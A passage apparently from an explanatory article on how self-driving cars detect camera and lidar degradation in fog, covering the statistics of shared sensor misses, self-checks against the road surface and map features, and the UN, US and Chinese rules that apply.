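2 × θ × (1 − θ)

and both miss her with probability θ². If θ is 10%, they disagree in 18% of encounters and both miss her in 1%. If θ is 90%, they again disagree in 18%, but both miss her in 81%. The monitor raises an alarm equally often in the two fogs, although the second is far more dangerous. When both sensors are completely blind, they agree perfectly, just as they do on an empty road.

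Antonante and colleagues calculated that their graph can always identify up to five simultaneous faults if every test works reliably, and up to three if a test may give the wrong result when everything it compares is faulty. Under a still more cautious assumption about the tests, there is no such guarantee.

In fog, a car can better check its sensors by looking for something that must be there, such as the road surface. It can count the lidar points on the road without comparing them with the camera image, and fog removed most of these points in the Ingolstadt hall. A camera can do the same with lane markings or with buildings on a stored map. Radar can also help if it detects cars at 80 metres that both the lidar and the camera miss.

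A monitor helps least if it fails in the same fog as the sensors, as Tesla's camera-based degradation detection may have done. In the example with thin and thick fog, both cameras missed the same 181 pedestrians in a million. If a monitor detects 90% of foggy encounters, regardless of the fog's density, and the car then drives slowly enough to be safe, 18 of those misses remain. If the 10% it fails to detect are all in thick fog, 36 remain.

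### Legal duties

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-type roads and the driver may look away. It requires the car to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate, for example by slowing down or handing back control. For speeds up to 60 km/h, the sensors must cover at least 46 metres ahead. In the analysis above, neither the camera nor the lidar would see that far in fog with 100-metre visibility. The driver normally gets at least ten seconds to take over. A car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres in that time, so it has to slow down while it waits.

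UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible. Manufacturers must declare the system's limits, and the car must inform the driver when it detects that it has reached one. This requirement does not cover limits that the car reaches without detecting them.

The American rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, requires new cars to avoid pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. As issued in 2024, it gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The car must also warn the driver when a blocked sensor, such as a radar with mud on its cover, impairs the braking system. However, the rule's track tests take place in clear air.

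China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems in September 2025, with a proposed start date of January 2027. Cars must meet mandatory standards to be sold in China, whereas manufacturers follow ISO standards voluntarily unless a law or contract refers to them.
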